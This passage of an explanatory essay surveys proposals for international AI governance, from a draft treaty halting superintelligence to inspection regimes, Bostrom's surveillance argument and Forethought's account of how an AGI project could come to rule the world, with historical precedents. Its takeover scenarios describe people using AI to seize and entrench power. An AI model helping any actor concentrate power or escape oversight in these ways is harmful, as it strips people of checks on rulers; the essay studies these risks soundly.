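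### The limits on research

Ideas are hard to control because they have no serial numbers, draw no power, and can be carried across a border unnoticed. But a treaty that controlled only chips would gradually stop working. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could do that in a week.

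The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across scattered computers. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

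Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A few people pursuing an entirely new approach on ordinary computers would still be hard to find.

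Carlsmith doubts that research limits could hold between rivals for long. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If leading developers paused and research elsewhere continued at that pace, a secret project with 10% of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, but AI that helps with research could speed it up again. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, and he thinks those years would be the most valuable for safety research. He thinks a halt lasting decades, which the draft is designed to allow, would be much less secure.

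### Inspections and the response to violations

The draft relies heavily on informants. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, forbids retaliation, and offers informants and their families asylum abroad.

Any member could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Each inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft's weaker rule would leave each superpower relying on spies and informants to detect the other's violations.

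A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

The draft's next step is "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could take them against another member or an outsider without first getting the council's permission. It would not have to prove that the target wanted superintelligence, because the draft assumes this aim behind any unauthorised development above the limits. Force should be a last resort except in emergencies, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the treaty as an excuse to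 change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but they think the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

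### Stopping AI and approving it

The draft mostly provides powers to stop AI development. Carlsmith calls this "red-lighting" and calls the power to approve development "green-lighting". The two powers require different knowledge. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity use without learning how anyone's model works, but deciding whether a more powerful model is safe enough to build requires studying the developer's methods, which may be among its country's most valuable secrets.

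Strict oversight can work fairly well within one country. A company submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The regulator reads it in confidence and decides whether to grant approval, while the company keeps its secrets and its rivals stay in business. The US aviation regulator similarly certifies aircraft without building any, so a regulator can have the power to approve a technology without controlling it.

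Finding a neutral regulator for two hostile states is much harder. Suppose an American company submits a safety case to an international body to get its next model approved. Some of the body's staff are Chinese, or might secretly work for China. The US government would have to assume that the company's methods will leak. If it also suspects that China has a hidden AI project, it would expect each leak to speed up that project and shorten how long a pause could safely last. China would have the same worry about its own companies' secrets. Carlsmith thinks this could be a significant barrier to cooperation even when both sides sincerely want it.

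He considers four ways around this problem, each with a drawback. The two sides could share their methods openly, but the leader would lose much of its advantage, even if the agreement later collapsed. They could refuse to approve anything, but then they could not build on safety research as it improved, and fewer countries might want to join. AI tools might eventually check a safety case without revealing its contents to the other side, though nobody has shown that this would work. Or one coalition could impose limits on its rivals and give them no part in approvals, which would reduce the leaks but would concentrate more power in the coalition.

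The draft postpones most of this problem. Its inspectors would see the code and data for mid-sized runs, but those runs could use only methods already on the approved list, so inspectors would learn less about the newest techniques. The draft suggests conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence, such as years of proven success in alignment research, but leaves the details open.

An older proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would keep AI developers' secrets in their own countries. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license and inspect their own developers, and the organisation would check that each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse products that relied on AI from countries that failed, and might also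 stop selling those countries chips. The United States can similarly bar the airlines of a country that doesn't meet international aviation safety standards. The proposal doesn't cover military AI. It also requires the United States and China to trust each other's regulators to judge their own companies, when both governments badly want their own companies to win.

### A conditional treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would stop only the models that examiners judge too dangerous. Once a model passed a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would test it at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would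 report how much compute their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

The proposal leaves the threshold to the institutes. The other plans that Scholefield and colleagues review suggest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The number matters less here than in the draft ban, because crossing it leads to an examination rather than a prohibition. Most of the information would stay with national institutes and regulators. If a developer refused to pause, its own government would have to force it to. The treaty sets no penalty for a government that refused to do so, though its designers think trade and a share in AI's benefits could encourage governments to comply.

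This treaty would ban much less than the draft agreement but depend much more on good judgement. Inspectors can establish that a run used too many operations, whereas "unacceptable risk" depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They would also let institutes demand a safety case, but secrecy is again a problem because an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. The others would then have to accept its verdict without seeing all the evidence.

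### A network with no central authority

The mildest design has no central body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that the world will end up with a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. Together they would build a shared understanding of the science, set standards, spread AI's benefits and protect collective security. Climate policy already works this way, through separate treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities.

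Such a network can grow without a comprehensive treaty. Each institution can choose its own members, so a few willing countries can start work on a problem while a UN body deals with questions that need every country's participation. Institutions would collect different information from different parties, and many of the early agreements would be voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that this can leave gaps and duplicate work. A country that dislikes one institution's rules can also turn to another or set up a rival. Present arrangements are already somewhat similar, since the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and the White House accord have different participants and no common authority.

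A network could still help considerably with shared standards and scientific advice. It is poorly suited to halting the development of superintelligence, because a halt fails if one capable country continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

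## How global oversight could turn into authoritarian rule

A loose network of agreements could not enforce a worldwide halt, and any authority able to do so would hold a great deal of power. Scholars debated this trade-off well before anyone drafted an AI treaty, often in relation to other dangers.

### The case for policing the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck rather than particular care.

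He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep that secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities, even though almost everyone else would be horrified.

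Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is today's, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

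Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He calls it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies:

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops everyone who tries, in every country |
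| Safe first strike | A few powerful states can cause devastation and have a strong reason to do it | Global governance that binds those states |
| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global governance that makes every country regulate them |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment has a hidden danger and destroys the planet by accident | More caution from whoever goes first, provided that others don't rush in afterwards |

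He finds two gentler solutions inadequate. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and ruinously expensive, although he supports slowing the most dangerous lines of research. Making people kinder would help with a handful of hostile states, but a few people would still want to destroy a city. That leaves much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them.

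Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output, at about $140 per person per year.

Even a very accurate system of this kind would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught all of them but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand, an invented but generous error rate, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom suspects that the public would support locking up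 a hundred innocent people for every real attacker after losing a few great cities.

Believing that AI is dangerous does not automatically lead to support for these controls. In a note, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a problem of incentives among a few powerful actors, like the safe first strike. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. The remedy is authority over a few states and companies, which does not require anyone to wear a surveillance tag. AI would become more like the easy-nukes case if people could build a dangerous system with equipment they had at home.

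### Bostrom's own cautions

Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and global governance, because he considers them well known, and he does not conclude that the benefits outweigh them. He does say that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, "it could be game over for political progress", because the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative.

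Timing makes the problem worse, because a system like the panopticon would take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give governments only days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that someone might activate it. He also suggests that building a system carefully in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because governments would not need to build a cruder one in a panic. That is possible, but he gives no evidence on whether this benefit would outweigh the risk of someone activating the system.

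He defends two powers that are narrower than general world government. One is to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the other is to settle disputes between states when failure would be devastating. But a camera that can spot someone building a bomb can also spot someone printing a banned newspaper. Only rules limit the camera to the first use, and a would-be dictator would change those rules first.

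### Why outside rivals matter

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that uniting the world against catastrophe could itself be catastrophic. In draft excerpts published on the economics site Econlib (2005), he first notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

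Caplan argues that succession is a problem for totalitarian regimes because they survive only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. A regime could try to shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but a country that shuts out the world falls dangerously behind its rivals. So as long as free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to influences that may weaken their faith in it. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and could shut those influences out. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government", and the great technological danger is anything that helps with succession.

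A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that free countries threaten totalitarian ones by example as well as by force, because their existence makes people under totalitarian rule restive. It adds that no totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but that most people under a world government would never have lived in such a democracy. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere else to go.

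The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or even forever. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself. Past regimes have fallen to outside enemies, resistance at home, or changes that came with new leaders. 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI could help a dictator guard against all three by running superior weapons, watching for opposition, and pursuing the dictator's goals after his death. Error-correcting copies could keep those goals from drifting. It also notes that no regime has come close to such dominance, and that new technology could help people resist.

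An AI could continue a ruler's control after death only if it reliably kept the goals the ruler gave it. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that, which is one of the main reasons some people want a halt to superintelligence development. If a halt kept everyone from obtaining superintelligence, the officials enforcing it wouldn't have it either. They could still build an oppressive regime with ordinary surveillance, but like other rulers, they would grow old and face challenges from ambitious deputies.

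Caplan (Econlib, 2008) quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Caplan's estimate is consistent with this if his risk is spread evenly, since it would then come to about 0.5% per century. But both estimates are guesses, and their definitions differ somewhat, so their agreement is not much evidence that either is right.

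Caplan also warned that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the excuse for world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". Whether it is greater depends on how likely the other catastrophes are. In the same post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, though the book also covered AI. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could accept everything Caplan says about rivals and still want a treaty.

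An AI treaty falls far short of unification. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, countries would keep their own armies, laws and elections. Russia, India or France could still embarrass a tyrannical neighbour, shelter its exiles or fight it. Caplan's argument applies fully only if oversight comes to remove those rivals or make them powerless. That could happen if surveillance kept expanding, if the body that approved AI came to own it, or if one state enforced the rules through military dominance.

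### Surveillance that follows shrinking computers

The authority enforcing a treaty that limits compute can begin by watching large data centres, which few people own. But as methods improve, a smaller computer can train an equally capable model. The authority must then lower its limits and watch more people, or accept that the treaty prevents less and less. If it kept lowering the limits, it would eventually be inspecting universities and small businesses, and perhaps homes. Somebody could then use the same inspectors and records against political opponents.

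The speed of this process depends on how quickly the need for compute falls. Carlsmith relies on a 2024 estimate that it halves every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate, with efficiency improving about sixfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every 4.6 months. The paper used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same tests.

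Suppose a leading developer pauses and a rival with a share *s* of its compute carries on. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, the rival catches up after

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

months. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute needs the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings. One with 1% needs about 6.6. The last column of the table applies the same sum to the draft treaty, which lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without declaring them. It gives the time until a single chip can do what 16 could do at the start.

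| Compute needed halves every | Rival with 10% catches up | Rival with 1% catches up | One chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 47 months | 93 months | 56 months |
| 8 months (central 2024 estimate) | 27 months | 53 months | 32 months |
| 5 months (fast end) | 17 months | 33 months | 20 months |
| 4.6 months (sixfold a year) | 15 months | 31 months | 19 months |

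The newer estimate cuts the time a pause would gain by more than 40%. Under that estimate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about a year and a half to give the same protection.

These figures assume that the leader stops completely, and that the rival already knows the leader's methods and keeps the same amount of compute throughout. They also assume that better methods help a small project as much as a large one. The shakiest assumption is that methods improve as fast during a pause as before it, since they could improve faster or slower. Ho and colleagues also reduce a model's abilities to one number, so a rival that had caught up on benchmarks might still be behind on the abilities that make a model dangerous.

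A rival that catches up has only matched the leader's old model, which would not be an emergency if that model was not dangerous. The case for tightening the limits is strongest if the pause began just short of a dangerous level of ability.

Supporters of a halt reply that critics exaggerate the proposal, and for the early years the numbers largely support them. Suppose the leader had a million chips. A rival with 1% as many would have 10,000, a cluster large enough that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. A group with 100 chips would be much harder to find, but with only 0.01% of the leader's compute, it would need almost nine years to catch up at the older rate or about five at the newer one. During those years inspectors could leave ordinary people alone, unless a government secretly linked many small clusters into one large project.

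Monitoring chips is also much less intrusive than monitoring research. Carlsmith thinks the United States might be able to become confident that China was building no new data centres, but would find it far harder to rule out a secret team working on better algorithms. Even within one country, the surveillance needed for high confidence that no such team existed "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", he writes. It would have to cover people and what they say to each other. Without it, each government might expect the other to continue its research, and so secretly continue its own.

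Even monitoring AI chips can reveal a lot about people. A nuclear inspector can check that uranium goes to power stations without learning what anyone does with the electricity. But AI chips do the customer's work themselves, so an inspector may have to look at that work to find out whether a data centre is running something forbidden. The work could include medical records or private conversations.

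Another reply is that banning an activity doesn't make a state authoritarian. Democracies ban many things, and Carlsmith notes that governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons. He is fairly optimistic that a committed government could restrict AI research within its own borders. The reply is right about bans in general, but how intrusive a ban is depends on how many violations the authorities can tolerate. Some murders happen even though every country bans murder, yet few people want the police to watch every home. Bostrom's argument for total surveillance applies when a single violation would be a disaster.

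People who think the first superintelligence would kill everyone believe that even one violation of a ban would be too many, so their ban would threaten privacy more than an ordinary criminal law does. The authorities could enforce it strictly by watching data centres as long as breaking it takes thousands of chips, but not once a few chips are enough.

This route to authoritarian rule depends on governments continuing to tighten the controls, which is the step most likely to fail. Voters would see the surveillance spreading, companies would want to use better methods, and governments might quarrel over each new limit. Carlsmith doubts that controls on compute could hold for decades. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that a halt is unlikely to last for ever. If they are right, the ban will probably lapse or give way to approved development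 before inspectors reach anyone's home. That makes permanent tyranny less likely, but it also means the halt could end before superintelligence is safe.

The authority created to enforce a halt could outlast it. Governments could find other uses for a register of chips, inspectors and a legal right to question researchers. Even a temporary halt could therefore do lasting damage, although the damage would be much more limited if the halt ended while monitoring covered only large data centres.

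### When the body that approves AI also owns it

An authority that only forbids AI development doesn't acquire a more powerful AI of its own, but one that oversees continued development could. Rival governments that distrust a shared examiner could reveal their secrets to each other instead. But once the United States and China had shared all their methods, they would have less reason to run separate projects, and a single project might be cheaper and easier to supervise. If they merged their projects, the same organisation would both develop AI and examine it. Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power when a plan puts AI development into a single project, such as a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory.

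*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, explains how such a project might end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever builds it first must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then improved itself quickly enough to become superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast and disarm other powers without bloodshed. Nobody could then force the board to hand power back, though it could choose to.

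What could stop the board depends on who runs the project:

- A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and could take it over.
- A single government has no such authority above it. But foreign governments could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shared the model.
- A group of governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain.

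Forethought nevertheless thinks that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a project run by several governments. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within the project. A joint project therefore replaces some external checks with internal ones. On Caplan's account this is risky, because outsiders have often defeated or outlasted a regime after its internal checks had failed.

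A larger membership would not necessarily make the project more democratic. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join a joint AGI project, the figure was 31%. Forethought therefore favours a coalition of democracies over a project open to all. It argues that the biggest gain comes from moving away from one-person rule. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a crude measure, since a citizen of a member country might have no real influence over the board. A narrower coalition would also give excluded countries more reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety in a project of their own, or attack.

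The merger is the step most likely to fail in a truly global project. The American and Chinese governments would each have to share the methods behind their most valuable technology with their main rival, while suspecting that rival of running a secret programme. They would find it easier to agree to ban certain models, as the draft treaty proposes, than to build one together.

A merger among allies is easier to imagine. It would leave powerful rivals outside, at least at first, so it would become a world government only if its AI left everyone else far behind. Forethought says nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated such a burst of progress would be, and lists "not much" as one possible result of building AGI. Ho and colleagues found that in late 2025 the ten most capable models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier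 was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap was equivalent to between four and five months of progress.

AI now helps build its successors, which makes a sudden lead more plausible than it used to be. Merging the leading developers would also remove the competitors that keep any one developer's lead small. A safety agreement that merged them could create the kind of lead Forethought worries about, even without especially fast progress.

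### One state as the world's police

The rules might also come from a single powerful country. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument doesn't require a fair or fully legitimate world authority. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

Carlsmith is particularly worried about this kind of enforcement, even by a democracy. He discusses a 2024 essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer countries that supported it a share of AI's benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in the same year that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear America would win the race. Neither plan was mainly meant to enforce a halt, but Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could use its superiority to make others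 slow down.

A state that enforces AI limits on other countries needs better AI than theirs to keep its advantage, so it has a strong reason to exempt its own military from the limits. The other countries would have to trust its promise to use that AI only for enforcement, because they would have no inspectors in its laboratories and no veto over its decisions. The draft treaty would at least give the United States and China a veto each, so neither could use the council against the other.

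If one state enforced the global rules, a would-be dictator could take control of that state without having to capture a world body. 80,000 Hours thinks the takeover of one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Elections and courts could still prevent such a takeover. But rulers have always needed large numbers of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, and a state that used AI for policing would need fewer of them.

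Gaining that much dominance is the step most likely to fail. A country with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike is very hard to coerce, however good its enemy's AI is. Bostrom notes that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small and simple arsenals. But rivals would probably see the danger coming and act before they became helpless.

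Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope that countries will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This would keep several powers in existence, which Caplan thinks matters most, and it would need no world authority. Carlsmith considers the arrangement dangerously unstable because it would stop working once one country learned to defend itself against sabotage. An attempt at dominance therefore seems more likely to end in a standoff or a war than in a world dictatorship, although a war between great powers could also be catastrophic.

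A state might seek this kind of dominance even if nobody had proposed a halt. Oversight adds to the danger mainly when it gives the strongest state a respectable reason to try, or leads other countries to disarm while that state does not.

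## How governments have used comparable powers

No body has ever had the power to halt AI development worldwide, so arguments about how such a body could lead to tyranny remain untested. But governments have held similar, smaller powers for decades. They have sent inspectors into one another's factories, written financial rules for nearly every country and, in 2026, forced two AI models off the market.

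Some of the powers described below stayed close to their purpose, and others did not. Each case resembles some part of the proposals for AI, and several are well documented only because a court or a rights group looked into a complaint. Because the cases are not a random sample, they provide little evidence of how often governments abuse such powers, but comparing them may help explain what makes abuse easier.

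### Nuclear inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras so that they would notice if enough for a bomb went missing. They count 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough.

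The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, mostly limits inspectors to declared material and agreed points in each plant. A government can reject an individual inspector, and the agency must protect commercial secrets. The IAEA can't fine or arrest anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the five exempt powers each have a veto.

These limits helped Iraq hide a bomb programme in the 1980s, even though part of the work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice and test dust for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 countries have accepted it. The inspectors' powers therefore grew after a failure, as critics of AI oversight would predict,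 but they expanded to cover more buildings, not the lives of ordinary people.

The nuclear inspections do not appear to have made member states more or less free. South Korea accepted them in 1975 under a dictatorship and became a democracy in 1987. Venezuela accepted them as a democracy and later became authoritarian. Japan has long been one of the most heavily inspected countries and has stayed free. Iran has also had many inspections, and its people have had little freedom.

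After the Gulf War, the Security Council set up a tougher inspection body, a special commission called UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq, and it had more trouble staying within its purpose. Its inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere, and they destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and exposed a biological weapons programme. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December. The commission had depended on governments for staff and equipment, which gave those governments an opportunity to use it for their own purposes. The draft treaty on superintelligence would go further by giving Washington and Beijing everything inspectors learn.

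Inspectors' findings can also help to justify an attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Israel had been preparing for months and might well have attacked anyway.

The nuclear precedent fits AI chips better than AI software. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and specific materials, whereas AI is hard even to define. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither.

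### Chemical weapons and a burnt thumb

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match in one respect, because its inspectors visit ordinary private companies. They inspect roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year. A government facing a short-notice challenge inspection can cover equipment unrelated to the complaint and take account of its own constitutional rules on searches. American law requires officials to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. It also contains a large loophole that lets the president deny an inspection on national security grounds.

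By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Members still cheated, including Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. But there is no evidence that inspections of chemical plants helped any government control its people.

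US federal prosecutors have stretched the domestic law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a laboratory worker in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car, door handle and letterbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The victim burned her thumb. Prosecutors used the law's broad definition of a chemical weapon to charge Bond, and she received a six-year sentence. In 2014, about seven years after she was charged, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant a law against chemical warfare to cover a domestic quarrel.

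The convention's international staff also faced pressure from a powerful member. In 2002 the United States organised a vote to dismiss José Bustani, the first director-general of the body that runs the inspections. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. This suggests the strongest members of an AI agency would try to control whoever ran it.

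### The Baruch Plan

A worldwide halt to AI might need far more power than either inspection system has. An American proposal of June 1946 would have created comparable power over atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, called for an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and license and inspect the rest. No country could have used a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

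The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the Baruch Plan never took effect. The plan is the nearest precedent for the merged AI project that worries Carlsmith and Forethought, but because it was never tried, there is no evidence about whether a body that could forbid, approve and own a technology would have stayed within its mandate.

Chesterman, discussing a history by Waqar Zaidi, notes that plans for an international air force had also failed. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed almost the opposite of Baruch's idea. Countries would share civilian nuclear technology widely in return for promises not to seek the bomb.

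The nuclear and chemical regimes are therefore the ones great powers would accept. Their weakness may explain their good record on political freedom as much as their safeguards do.

### Financial rules that reached charities

The rules against dirty money have affected many more people. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and, since 2001, the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members and its standards are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Reviewers grade each country, and the FATF publishes lists of those with serious gaps. Banks then treat the listed countries as risky. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing made countries criminalise terrorist financing considerably sooner.

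One of the standards adopted in 2001 described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and required governments to prevent it. This gave governments that disliked charities and campaign groups a respectable reason to watch them:

- In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for records on 20 people and 37 organisations, many of them journalists and rights groups.
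- In December 2020, weeks before an election, Uganda froze the accounts of two large networks of civil society groups over alleged terrorist financing. It released them after the vote.
- In the same month Turkey passed a law on financing weapons of mass destruction. Most of its articles dealt with other matters, and one let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges but had not been convicted.

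The FATF's 2021 review of unintended consequences listed the undue targeting of non-profits and the curtailment of human rights among four main problems. The FATF blamed governments for misapplying its standards, which call for measures in proportion to the risk. But for years its reviewers marked countries down mainly for controlling too little, so a government that overreached had little to fear from them. In 2022 the FATF took Nicaragua off its list of countries under increased monitoring, although Nicaragua had by then closed more than a thousand non-profits and the FATF had voiced serious concern that the government was misusing the standards to suppress them.

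Independent evidence supports the complaint, though it has limits. In 2019 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, reported that 66% of the relevant cases her office had raised with governments since 2005 concerned security measures against civil society. But people write to a rapporteur when something has gone wrong, and her figure covers all kinds of security law. In democracies, the usual effect seems to have been inconvenience. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents American non-profits, found that two thirds of such groups working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers.

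The FATF's global standard probably made repression easier to defend abroad, and gave it a ready-made legal form, more often than it caused it. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2016) studied laws that restrict foreign funding for non-profits and found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted one between 1993 and 2012. Governments tended to do so after competitive elections, when foreign money might have helped their opponents. Rulers who felt threatened therefore had their own reasons to restrict non-profits, and several already had the means.

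The proposed International AI Organization would work much like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It would certify countries and encourage others to cut trade with those that fail. National officials would apply the rules at home. Reviewers would presumably look hardest for lax enforcement, such as letting a laboratory run unlicensed, so a government that used AI licences to silence critics could still pass its review.

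### A treaty on cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian initiative. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 countries ratify it. Members must empower their police to preserve and seize data, collect details of communications as they happen, and intercept their content. They must also help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

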